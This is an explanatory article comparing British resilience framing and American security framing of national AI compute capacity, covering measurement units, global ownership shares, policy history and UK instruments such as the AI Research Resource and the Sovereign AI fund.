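# AI compute capacity in national policy: the resilience and security approaches of the United Kingdom and the United States

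## What compute capacity is, and what resilience and security mean in policy

Compute is the processing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The word also covers the chips, data centres and electricity that provide this power. Compute capacity is the amount of compute a country, company or public agency can use. Governments have paid for large computers for decades, mainly for weather forecasting and science. In the 2020s they began to treat AI compute as a national concern, something to build at home, guard and sometimes withhold from others. The United Kingdom and the United States both do this, but their officials mostly give different reasons. British ministers tend to speak of resilience, by which they mean depending less on others and keeping access to compute when conditions change. American officials tend to speak of security, which includes staying ahead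 of rivals, denying them compute and assuring supply to the military.

### Chips, data centres and electricity

AI models run on specialised chips, the best known of which is the graphics processing unit (GPU). GPUs were first designed for video games and perform many simple calculations at once. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips. A single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI.

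*Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024), a briefing for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, describes compute as a stack made up of chips, the software that lets programmers use them, and the cabling, servers and cooling around them. The chips do little without the other parts. People interviewed for the briefing suggested that most researchers and start-ups need only small clusters of GPUs, but may need more help with software and skills. A government can therefore buy many chips and gain less usable capacity than it paid for.

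Compute capacity also depends on electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI compute draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state. Land, grid connections and generation take years to arrange, which is why both countries devote so much of their AI plans to energy.

Developers use compute for training and inference. Training is the long calculation that produces a model, usually on one large cluster of tightly connected chips. Inference is running the finished model each time somebody uses it. The Starmer government, which left office in 2026, said in its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) that it expected inference to make up most of total demand. It added that training depends less on location, while inference may benefit from being near the data or the users. An outage at a training cluster delays the next model, whereas an inference outage immediately cuts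 off users who rely on the model, such as hospitals.

### Why the figures rarely match

Policy documents measure compute in at least four units, and carelessly comparing figures in different units can produce errors of a factor of two or more.

The first is speed, measured in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. Each operation is one piece of arithmetic, and an exaFLOPS is a quintillion of them per second (a 1 followed by 18 zeros). The AI Research Resource (AIRR), Britain's network of publicly funded AI supercomputers, had 21 "AI exaFLOPS" in 2025. The UK government illustrates this speed by saying that a billion people with calculators, each doing one sum a second, would need about 665 years to match one second of AIRR's work.

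That number depends on precision, which is how many binary digits (bits) the chip uses to store each number. Scientific simulation often needs 64 bits, while AI can use 16 or 8, and a chip processes more short numbers per second than long ones. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a reference chip, has a rated peak of about 2,000 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and half that at 16. The British explanation of the unit doesn't include the precision, so 21 exaFLOPS could describe roughly 10,600 H100s or 21,000 of them. Nvidia also publishes ratings twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip half of the arithmetic, and by that rating at 8 bits, 5,300 H100s would be enough.

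Analysts try to get round this by converting all chips into H100-equivalents. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes the method as dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Where a chip cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead. The conversion leaves out memory and software, a significant omission because real performance also depends on them. On 18 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks step by step) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold when capacity was counted only in 8-bit operations.

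Simple chip counts are a worse measure of capacity. China received about 18% of the world's AI chips between 2022 and mid-2026 but less than 10% of the computing power, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in Banyan Hill's investor newsletter, *Chart of the Week*.

GPU-hours measure the amount of computing work rather than its speed, as kilowatt-hours do for electricity. A thousand GPUs running for a week supply 168,000 GPU-hours. Research programmes often ration access in GPU-hours, though a new chip does as much work in one hour as an old one does in several.

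Planners measure data centres in megawatts. This helps grid operators decide what to connect, but it is a much weaker guide to computing capacity, because newer chips do more computing per watt. A megawatt figure can also refer to either the chips or the whole site. Epoch AI notes that a whole AI data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling use the rest. The British roadmap sets a target for public machines in exaFLOPS (420 by 2030) but forecasts the country's total need in gigawatts (at least 6 by 2030), so these two figures alone do not show what share of that need the public machines would meet.

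### Who holds it

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Companies that run cloud data centres on this scale are called hyperscalers. The estimate covers chips from five manufacturers and misses some owners, but the trend towards concentrated ownership is clear enough.

AI compute is even more concentrated by country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reported on 27 October 2026 that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. That leaves less than a fifth for all other countries, including Britain. The American share of new computing power has also risen, from 60–63% a year in 2022–24 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to figures relayed by Banyan Hill.

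The estimate for China is the least reliable. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its count of Chinese systems as a lower bound because it includes only verified systems and China discloses little. ChinaTalk published two independent estimates, one based on chip supply and the other on what Chinese models would need, and both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk considers that figure reliable only to within an order of magnitude, since smuggling and remote rental of foreign machines are hard to track. An older Epoch AI count from May 2025, which looked at large clusters instead of trade, put China's share at 15% and the United States' at about three-quarters. The United States leads despite these uncertainties, but the size of its lead is unclear.

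Where a chip is, who owns it and who uses it are separate questions. A data centre in Wales can belong to a company in Seattle and serve a customer in Paris, so a minister who describes capacity as "British" could be referring to its location, ownership or use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) adds a count of chip use to earlier counts of total stock and ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, do not own most of the compute they use. Epoch AI also thinks that most AI compute is probably used by someone other than the frontier developers.

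Model development is concentrated too. Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI (2026), counted 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. A producer state hosts developers of the most capable models, and a dependent state relies on developers in other countries. The United States is clearly a producer state, while Britain is mostly a dependent one.

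These are shares of a fast-growing total. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, when buyers rushed for chips after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI found hints of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips shows up in its sales.

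At this rate of growth, a country can expand its compute and still lose share of the world's stock. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, a country that adds nothing loses about three-fifths of its share. The planned twentyfold expansion of the AIRR between 2025 and 2030 works out at about 1.8-fold a year, which is slower than the world's stock is growing now.

### Framing, resilience, preparedness and securitisation

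Officials use framing to explain why a government should care about these figures. In the standard definition, from 1993, the American communication scholar Robert Entman wrote that to frame is to select some aspects of a situation and make them more prominent, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. For example, two officials may both correctly note that a country imports nearly all of its AI chips, but frame this differently. One might call it a fragile supply line and propose more suppliers and a reserve. The other might see a chokepoint that a hostile state could seize, and propose alliances and export controls (rules that require a government licence before certain goods or technology go to certain people or places).

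Resilience came into policy from ecology, among other fields. In 1973 the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished it from stability, which is a system's ability to return quickly to its usual state after a disturbance. A resilient system can absorb a large disturbance and persist, even if it fluctuates wildly in the process. Holling's example was the forests of eastern Canada, which persist even though outbreaks of an insect called the spruce budworm periodically kill great numbers of fir trees. Similarly, a data centre that has run for five years without a fault is stable, but it may not be resilient if it depends on one substation.

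British emergency planners gave "resilience" a more administrative meaning. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires councils, emergency services and health bodies to assess the risk of emergencies and keep plans for them. For these planners, resilience is the ability of a community, a service or a piece of infrastructure to withstand disruption and recover from it. The cause of a disruption matters less to them than its consequences, since a flood, a strike and a cyberattack can all cut off the same hospital. A resilience approach to compute treats processing power as something society depends on, which must stay available or be restored whatever the disruption.

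Preparedness is narrower and means arrangements made before a crisis so that capacity can be used during it, such as a contract that gives a public agency priority on a company's machines, or an agreed list of the jobs to stop first. A country may have a great deal of compute but no preparedness if nobody has decided who gets to use it in a crisis.

The usual theory of security is securitisation, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998. As Guo and Zhang (2026) summarise it in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, an issue becomes a security matter when people successfully present it as an existential threat that requires extraordinary measures. The process has four parts: something that someone says must be protected (such as the nation or its military lead), a threat to it, an audience that accepts the claim, and an exceptional measure that this acceptance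 justifies and ordinary politics would not have allowed. The audience may be a legislature, an industry or the public. If it does not accept the claim, securitisation has been attempted but not achieved.

Securitisation theory does not address whether the threat is real. Not every security argument is securitisation, since a licensing rule that officials adopt under an existing statute, with the usual consultation, may be routine. Security framing is the broader term for treating compute as a source of power that a state must keep from adversaries, protect from them and use to stay ahead of them.

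### Sovereignty and growth are different aims

Policy texts, especially British ones, mix resilience with two other aims. One is AI sovereignty, a state's ability to make its own choices about the AI it depends on. States differ on how much they must own to have it. The UK government rejects self-sufficiency as the standard. It wants to be able to act independently "where it matters most", which in practice means having capacity that is physically in Britain and serves national goals. Sellers use the word more loosely. Nvidia uses "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support or facilitate. Epoch AI notes that these projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, and that companies, not states, appear to own most of the hardware.

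A state can have either sovereignty or resilience without the other. If it owns a single large data centre, it fully controls that centre but may lose everything in one fire. Renting from three foreign providers in different countries would let it withstand a fire at one site, but it could still lose access if the governments of those countries cut it off.

Economic growth is a third aim, measured by investment, jobs and exports. A data centre that serves overseas customers adds to national income but may not help anyone at home in an emergency. The UK government argues that building in Britain, in the AI Growth Zones it has chosen for large data centres, strengthens the economy, ends reliance on overseas providers and insulates parts of the economy from global shocks. The claim about growth is plausible, but building in Britain does not in itself end reliance on overseas providers, because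 they can own data centres there too. Davies and Vipra found that public compute programmes in many countries also mix aims, and warned that the aims sometimes conflict.

### Four questions for a policy text

Because the meanings of these terms shift, it helps to ask four questions of any statement about compute: what is to be protected, from what, what counts as success, and who decides. The first two come more or less directly from securitisation theory. The third comes from emergency planning, and the fourth concerns authority, which is important in both traditions.

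The UK government argues in its roadmap that sovereign infrastructure lets the country protect sensitive data, direct resources to national priorities and "remain resilient in the face of global instability and supply chain disruption". The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in the same month, calls denying foreign adversaries access to advanced compute "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security".

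| Question | British sentence | American sentence |
|---|---|---|
| What is to be protected? | Sensitive data, national priorities and the country's ability to carry on | By implication, America's economic and military lead |
| From what? | Instability and broken supply chains, with no culprit named | Foreign adversaries who obtain advanced compute |
| What counts as success? | Capacity stays available and under national direction | Adversaries go without |
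| Who decides? | "We", meaning the government | The executive branch, led by the Commerce Department, with industry consulted |

The third row matters most. Britain succeeds if the service keeps running, regardless of how much capacity China has. American success is measured relative to rivals, so the United States could double its capacity and still fail if a rival tripled its own. Neither sentence includes a threshold. The British roadmap gives figures in exaFLOPS and gigawatts, but these measure size. A resilience target would look more like a maximum time to restore a service, or the share of work that could move to another site.

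The UK government says public machines will supply only a small share of British compute and private companies the vast majority. This complicates the "we" in the fourth row, because the state can decide little about most of that capacity unless it has a contract or a law to rely on.

Both governments use the language of resilience and security, but they differ in emphasis. In the British roadmap, ministers write about a "global race", defence, and using the AIRR to respond to "security scenarios". The US government wants a more reliable electricity grid, supply chains safe from disruption and plans to keep critical services going when AI systems fail, all of which British emergency planners would recognise as resilience measures. It also proposes agreements that would give the Department of Defense priority access to computing in a national emergency, a form of preparedness that serves a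 military aim.

Counting words would therefore reveal little. Guo and Zhang mapped which terms cluster together in official AI texts from the European Union, the United States and China. They found "safety" near "health" in the European documents, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. They left Britain out, and their American texts include an executive order that President Trump has since rescinded, so the study doesn't show how Britain and the United States differ today. But it does give good reason to expect that "resilience" may mean different things in British and American papers.

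## The British case for treating compute as a matter of resilience

British ministers and their advisers broadly argue that hospitals, laboratories and firms will come to depend on AI, and that Britain is exposed to decisions made abroad because a few foreign companies own most of the compute behind it. They say building everything at home would cost far more than the country can afford, so Britain should keep some capacity of its own, buy from several suppliers, and become so good at a few things that nobody would want to exclude it.

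### The argument, step by step

The claim that the country will depend on AI is partly a forecast, since the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, described AI use across the British economy as modest in mid-2025. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), from Cambridge University's AI programme, ai@cam, points to diagnostic tools in the National Health Service (NHS), fraud detection in banks, and small firms that run their operations on a few platforms. Older medical equipment keeps working if its maker stops supporting it, but an AI system needs updates and data connections, which the provider can restrict or change without warning. The institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) argues that such services should keep running in all circumstances once the country relies on them.

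The evidence for concentration is firmer. Liz Kendall, technology secretary until July 2026, said in a speech at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI compute. The speech, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (2026), is the fullest ministerial statement of the resilience case. Her figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate and includes the compute those companies own in Britain. The Blair Institute estimates that the computing capacity located in Britain is about 1.8 gigawatts, or 3% of the world's total, and that much of it is poorly suited to AI.

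People who make the case worry about shortages, coercion and sudden loss of access. The Blair Institute warns that even trusted partners might serve their own economies first if compute ran short. Kendall said in January 2026 that some states were already turning the AI supply chain into a weapon (*Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*). RUSI's invitation to her April speech, *Tech Sovereignty and the UK in the World Today*, quoted the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, on great powers "using economic integration as coercion". ai@cam adds that a provider can withdraw AI remotely and instantly, whereas a factory takes time to close. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend two models for all foreign nationals, as Mint's *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start* recounts.

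Hardly anyone in this debate proposes self-sufficiency. The Blair Institute estimates that a serious attempt to train frontier models would take 15 to 30 gigawatts and more than £40 billion in Britain, where industrial electricity costs four times as much as in the United States. The data centres would still be filled with chips from Taiwan. Kendall said Britain would not "pull up the drawbridge", and Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) dismisses attempts at self-sufficiency as hopeless.

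Britain is left with a mixture of the three tiers of compute set out in the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. Sovereign compute is capacity that the public sector owns or allocates, domestic compute is private capacity in Britain, and international compute is capacity that Britain reaches through agreements with other countries. The Blair Institute thinks the open question is how much of each the country needs. Kendall added an aim that has little to do with quantity, which is that Britain should be a "keystone" in the world's technology and an "indispensable partner" with leverage over the issues that matter most to it.

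### From science to security

The reasons were different in March 2023, when a panel under Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and Google vice president, finished the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023). The panel rested its case on four points: compute brings large economic and social benefits, the government's ambitions require it, the market will not supply enough, and Britain was falling behind. None of the four concerns disruption. The panel gave benefit-cost ratios for earlier investments that ran from 6.5 to 19.5. It also counted supercomputers. In 2005 only the United States had more supercomputing capacity than Britain and Japan. By November 2022 Britain ranked tenth, with 1.3% of the world total. (That count covers publicly ranked supercomputers, so it is no guide to whether the Blair Institute's 3% represents progress.)

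The review treats dependence as a problem for scientists, because British researchers were about to lose direct access to new European machines such as Jupiter, the European Union's first exascale computer (one that reaches at least an exaFLOPS). The panel also noted that during the pandemic in 2020, Britain's best public machine could model only parts of the virus. Japan's Fugaku, about 100 times as powerful, simulated how droplets carry the virus from person to person, and this work influenced policy on masks. The panel used the comparison to show what more compute does for research, though an emergency planner would read it as a lesson about having capacity in place before a crisis.

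The government promised £900 million for exascale and AI computing on publication, according to techUK's *The UK's Future of Compute Review is published*. The sharpest objection came from people who supported the spending. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, complained that the panel had given one short paragraph to the new risks of compute-intensive AI and recommended nothing about them. The five signatories worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and OpenAI, and wrote in their own names and not GovAI's. They thought compute was an unusually good point for oversight, because the hardware sits in few places, is easy to count and is hard to duplicate. They made four proposals:

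- Researchers who want large amounts of public compute should have to show responsible use or accept outside review.
- Companies should report training runs above a very high threshold, and perhaps later need a licence for them.
- Compute providers should check who their largest AI customers are, as banks do.
- The public programme should give academics access to existing frontier models, so that they can scrutinise them without training their own.

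This objection is awkward for a resilience case, because making a supercomputer more reliable also helps anyone who misuses it. The government has responded mostly by testing models. In November 2023 it set up what is now the AI Security Institute, whose scientists examine new models for dangerous abilities. In April 2026 they confirmed Anthropic's claim that its Mythos model could find new software vulnerabilities. Reporting by developers still depends largely on goodwill. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked companies to be transparent with the government and called for an international agreement on prompt incident reports, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

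In August 2024, a month after taking office, the Starmer government dropped the exascale supercomputer planned for Edinburgh, saying that its predecessor had promised the money without setting it aside. It revived the project in June 2025. The high returns forecast for the machine had evidently done little to protect its funding when budgets were tight. Capacity that the country needs to keep functioning has a stronger claim on a budget. This may be partly why the resilience argument appeals to a technology minister, though that is a guess about motive.

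When Keir Starmer launched the Action Plan in January 2025, he emphasised the opportunities AI offered. His speech, *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), began with Deb Kelly, a prison officer whose doctors had used AI to find the blood clot that caused her stroke. Six months later, the UK government described compute as an enabler of "scientific excellence, industrial competitiveness, and sovereign capability", and warned in its roadmap against relying too much on foreign infrastructure. The government still cited science and growth, but reducing that dependence had become a separate reason to build compute.

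In a 2026 speech at RUSI, Kendall linked the argument more closely to security. She compared AI with the navies, railways and power grids of earlier centuries and called it an engine of "economic power and hard power". She defined AI sovereignty as "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience in key national strategic priorities". The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology gave the speech a stronger headline, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, and described the purpose as protecting national security in a fractured world.

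Kendall's argument still differed considerably from the American one, because she did not propose to keep compute from anyone. She said China was investing to catch up and the United States was investing to stay ahead, and treated both as conditions Britain must cope with. She also promised to keep using the best technology and welcoming foreign investment, and described the relationship with Washington as deep and enduring. Although she wanted less dependence, she did not say which purchases Britain should stop making.

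In June Starmer announced a "sovereign compute strategy" to support British AI start-ups (Computer Weekly, *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment*, 2026). By late July he was out of office, and Burnham had other priorities: the cost of living, regional devolution and social care. Within a week Burnham had abolished Kendall's department and moved several AI functions to the centre of government, according to Ball's *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026). Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* quotes Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, calling the abolition "a big mistake" that would waste time. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gained a seat at Cabinet meetings.

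The new government's position on compute comes mainly from Narayan. In Eastern Eye's *Britain must shape AI future, not rely on others, says Kanishka Narayan*, he justifies data centres by the public's wish for "strong defence" and says that Britain needs "a sovereign level" of capacity so that it doesn't rely entirely on foreign-owned sites. He still wants Britain to use global technology, but on British terms. He has not said how much capacity the sovereign level would require. The stated aim of tripling data-centre capacity by 2030 applies to total capacity, regardless of who owns it.

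Burnham's interest in AI grew after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he suspects AI tools made possible. In his statement of 30 November, he discussed cyber defence and human control of AI, but not how much compute Britain should have. He also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would extend security rules to data centres and make operators report serious attacks within 24 hours. Resilience here means protecting the machines the country already has. This complements Kendall's aim of depending less on foreign providers but does not advance it, because the machines' owners stay the same.

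### What to build, and who will use it

The Blair Institute would build for deployment, which mostly means inference, and leave frontier training to richer countries. It compares three strategies.

| Strategy | What Britain would do | The institute's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Slow rollout | Let industry build where it likes and buy cheap compute abroad | Cheap, but leaves sensitive data and critical services exposed |
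| Accelerated diversification | Reach 3 to 5 gigawatts within a decade through about ten new AI data centres | Best option; needs reform of planning and energy more than public money |
| Shoot for the moon | Spend over £40 billion on 15 to 30 gigawatts in five years | The only route to frontier training, and unlikely to find the funds |

The institute estimates that the middle strategy would hold Britain's share of world computing power at roughly 3%, while failure could take it below 1%. The strategy is less ambitious than the government's target of 6 gigawatts by 2030, which the institute expects Britain to miss at the current pace of construction.

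Building capacity for deployment suits a resilience argument because users notice immediately when inference stops. Several medium-sized sites in different regions also survive a local failure better than one very large cluster. But only two of the institute's four reasons for home capacity are about resilience: keeping sensitive data in the country and keeping services running. The other two are that Britain needs compute to be credible in debates on AI governance, and that it should be ready if AI comes to match skilled adults at most cognitive tasks. The plan also leaves Britain exposed if a foreign company withdraws its model, because a British data centre can run only the models it still has.

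ai@cam pays more attention to that gap. It divides AI into layers, from research and data through hardware and models to applications and regulation, and asks which of them give Britain an advantage. It thinks domestic control may be necessary for some national security and democratic functions, and that a strong position in global networks will do for many others. It doubts whether the government's investments add up to sovereignty or to "managed dependence". Public money trains researchers and buys compute, then hospitals and departments sign up with large foreign providers, and British firms move abroad to find customers. Its example is Tract, an AI company that closed after two years because its founders found the British market too small and too resistant to change.

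ai@cam's main remedy is for the government to become an anchor customer, a large and dependable early buyer, for British AI. It argues that a country cannot store AI skills for later, since they improve through use. Plans based only on chips and megawatts overlook this, which is a real weakness. But a public service that buys British for strategic reasons may get a worse product, and one that relies on a single British supplier has only moved its weak point to Britain. Support for open-source models, which ai@cam also recommends, avoids some of these problems because many suppliers can run the same model.

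Chatham House proposes spreading the cost further by pooling effort with the dozens of countries that share this concern. It cites the precedent of gov.uk, the British government's website, whose design and code other governments have copied and adapted. Compute is harder to share than software in a shortage, because many governments can use copies of the same code, but two cannot use the same chip for urgent jobs at once.

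### Would leverage help in a disruption?

Leverage is the least tested part of the British case. Kendall's department promised to concentrate on a few strengths "so crucial that we can never be cut out". This can work only when someone is deciding whether to cut Britain off. Nobody makes that decision when a fire, a broken cable or a halt to chip production in Taiwan interrupts the service, and British strength in research or chip design would not restore it. In a worldwide shortage, Britain could bargain with another government, but that government would weigh British goodwill against the needs of its own hospitals and voters.

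Leverage is most useful against a deliberate restriction by a friendly state, but even then it has to work quickly. Kendall's strongest hardware example is Arm, whose processor designs are in almost every smartphone and a growing number of AI servers. If Britain stopped Arm from licensing new designs to American firms, servers already running would keep working and the harm would build up over years, whereas a cut-off from an AI service takes effect the same day. The government also doesn't own Arm, which belongs mostly to SoftBank, a Japanese group. Kendall also hoped that Britain might win 5% of the AI chip market, worth about $50 billion a year, but customers can replace a supplier with 5% of a market unless it makes something nobody else can.

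Even a monopoly does not guarantee independence. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, a far stronger niche than any Britain has in AI. Dutch governments have nevertheless restricted its sales to China under American pressure. ASML's monopoly gave the Netherlands a place in the negotiations over these restrictions, but it was also why the United States put pressure on the Dutch.

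Britain's most promising asset may be the AI Security Institute, which Chatham House believes gives the country standing "that capital cannot buy". There is some evidence for this. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* reported in October 2026 that the White House had reversed a ban on British access to the latest models from firms including Anthropic and OpenAI, after lobbying by Narayan. The institute's scientists were by then testing new models, including Google's Gemini. This shows that an ally can reverse a restriction and that a British minister can get a hearing in Washington. But the institute's reputation had not prevented the ban, and the sequence of events doesn't show which British asset, if any, persuaded Washington to lift it. Access for a team of government testers is also a much smaller concession than guaranteed service for the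 NHS.

Leverage is probably more useful before a disruption, when Britain is negotiating contracts and could ask for priority access or a copy of a model to keep. Its agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and Nvidia are non-binding, as ai@cam notes, so they give it little to enforce. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, also thinks Britain could gain leverage, but his plan includes a massive expansion of data-centre capacity and work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

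ai@cam's own example of resilience also favours capacity over bargaining power. When other countries restricted exports early in the pandemic, it helped Britain to have AstraZeneca, a vaccine manufacturer based in the country. The equivalent for AI would be machines in Britain, with usable models already stored on them and enough room for the services that cannot wait. Kendall's speech put no figure on how much capacity that would take.

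## How the British policy instruments work

British governments have assembled six main instruments for compute. Only the AI Research Resource gives the state AI computers it can direct itself. Through the other five, ministers invest in companies, promise to buy their products, help them build, regulate what they run, or control who may own them.

### The AI Research Resource

The largest AIRR machine is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. It has 5,400 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each of which joins a GPU of the H100's generation to a conventional processor. Cambridge has Dawn and its upgrade, Zenith, which opened in June 2026 after £36 million of public investment. Hazell (2026), in *UK Sovereign AI*, puts Zenith's performance at roughly six times Dawn's. (Hazell works for the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI.)

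The official figure of 21 AI exaFLOPS equals the output of 5,300 H100s at Nvidia's highest rating. The number of chips in Bristol is close to that, so the government almost certainly uses this rating. If it keeps doing so, the 2030 target of 420 exaFLOPS is equivalent to about 105,000 H100s.

The UK government has set aside over £1 billion for this expansion and expects yearly investment to pass £300 million in 2029. It will buy some dedicated supercomputers and rent other capacity from cloud companies, mainly for inference and for jobs that come in bursts. Renting is quick, but the companies with the most capacity to rent are American hyperscalers, so renting could deepen the dependence that ministers want to reduce. To limit this risk, the government intends to use several suppliers and make jobs easy to move between its own machines and the cloud. That would help if one supplier failed,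 as long as another had spare capacity.

No Act of Parliament requires the AIRR to exist. It depends on departmental budgets, which a later government can cut, as the Starmer government did with the Edinburgh machine in 2024.

Public bodies, academics and companies can apply through a general track for time on the machines for short projects. Scientists can respond to calls for longer projects on national priorities such as nuclear fusion, new materials and medical research. The AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit, a government body that supports British AI companies, each have a dedicated track and decide how to use it. The roadmap guarantees both bodies access but doesn't set how much time each gets. The institute has used Isambard-AI to study data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data.

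Start-ups apply through the Sovereign AI Unit. According to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*, they must do substantial AI research in Britain, and the unit judges them on relevance to British capability, growth plans, technical quality and need for compute. Only a small number get in, and the first round has closed.

Start-ups requested far more computing time than the machines could supply. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that the unit received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months. Running all 5,400 chips in Isambard-AI nonstop for a year would supply about 47 million. The start-ups had therefore requested about 1.4 years of the entire machine's time, with none left for scientists or the AI Security Institute. The average request was about 335,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running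 38 chips nonstop for a year.

Requests are an imperfect measure of need, since asking takes little effort and some projects may run for longer than a year. But even if the unit had turned down two-thirds of the requested hours, the rest would have used nearly half of Isambard-AI's capacity for a year. The unit responded by doubling the start-ups' allocation, but did not give the allocation's size in GPU-hours. Until new machines arrive, the extra hours have to come from other users' shares or from idle time.

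The AIRR would be most useful if a foreign company withdrew a model that British researchers relied on, because the researchers could run an open-weight model in Bristol instead. It could also take on urgent research in a pandemic, as the government says it will, but the machines would have to be cleared of other work. The AIRR would not keep hospitals' AI services running, because its machines are for research, they are already busy, and most of their capacity is at one site. If chip deliveries stopped, the existing machines would keep working, but Britain couldn't expand or replace them.

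### The Sovereign AI fund

The Sovereign AI Unit also has a fund of up to £500 million, which opened in April 2026. Much like a venture capital fund, it buys shares in young companies, usually alongside private investors, and gains if they grow. The British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, is its partner.

By the end of July the fund had bought shares in five companies, most recently OLIX, a London designer of inference chips, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*. In November the fund and the bank joined an investment round in Fractile, which designs AI chips in London and Bristol. The round raised over £500 million and valued Fractile at more than £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. The £500 million is easy to confuse with the size of the public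 fund, but it is the total from all investors, including CapitalG, the growth fund of Google's parent company. At that valuation, the fund's whole budget would have bought less than a tenth of Fractile, so the state can be a useful shareholder but can't control the company.

The unit also pays for datasets and automated laboratories, reimburses visa fees, and runs a scheme worth up to £180 million through which public bodies buy new AI systems from small British companies. It awarded the scheme's first two contracts in December 2026, according to LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme*. Arondite will receive £3.1 million for software that lets the Ministry of Defence switch between AI models from different suppliers without replacing the systems underneath. Doubleword will receive £2 million to help the government run leading models on machines in Britain.

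These contracts are much smaller than the fund, but they do more for resilience in the near term. If a supplier withdrew its model, the ministry could switch to another, whereas a shareholding in a chip designer would not help right away. Shareholdings improve resilience over years, if at all, when a company produces something that can replace a foreign product. Cosine, for example, is training a coding model with support from the programme and advice from British banks and defence firms, and planned to deliver it in late 2026. Hazell presents the model as a response to the American order of June 2026, after which Anthropic switched off its two strongest models for all customers worldwide.

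How good that substitute needs to be depends on the job. A bank might accept a weaker model for sorting its post during an outage, but not for defending its network against an attacker with a stronger one. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting, quoted in SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*, thinks businesses can gain a good deal of control through open-weight models, smaller specialist models and systems that can change providers, but that they remain strategically dependent if foreign companies control the most capable models.

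### The AI Hardware Plan

Seven weeks before leaving office, the Starmer government announced £1.1 billion for British AI hardware. The *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), allocates £750 million to a new AIRR supercomputer, up to £150 million to a venture fund, £120 million to innovation and £80 million to skills. Much of this funding overlaps with earlier announcements.

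| Sum | What it pays for | How it relates to other sums |
|---|---|---|
| Up to £2 billion | Public compute to 2030, under the 2025 roadmap | Includes the AIRR expansion and the Edinburgh supercomputer |
| Over £1 billion | The AIRR expansion | About £250 million from 2025 and £750 million from 2027 |
| Up to £750 million | Edinburgh's supercomputer for general science, planned for 2027 | Separate from the AIRR |
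| £750 million | The Hardware Plan's AIRR supercomputer, due in 2030 | Probably the £750 million already planned for the AIRR from 2027 |
| £400 million | Specialised chips for the new AIRR supercomputer | Part of that machine's £750 million |
| £150 million | An advance promise to buy new inference chips | Part of the £400 million for chips |
| Up to £150 million | The British Business Bank's money for a hardware fund led by the investor Playground Global | Separate from the promise to buy chips |
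| Up to £500 million | The Sovereign AI fund | Outside the £1.1 billion |

If the new supercomputer uses money from the 2025 roadmap, at most about £350 million of the £1.1 billion was new in June 2026.

The supercomputer will combine several kinds of chip, whereas most AI computers use a single type, usually from Nvidia. Different chips suit different jobs, and a mixed machine would let new designs run real research work alongside established ones. It would also depend less on any one supplier. However, researchers would have to do considerable work to make their software run on all of these chips.

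The promise to buy inference chips is an advance market commitment. The government agrees to buy a product that does not exist yet if it meets set requirements. Governments and charities have used the same method to encourage vaccine development.

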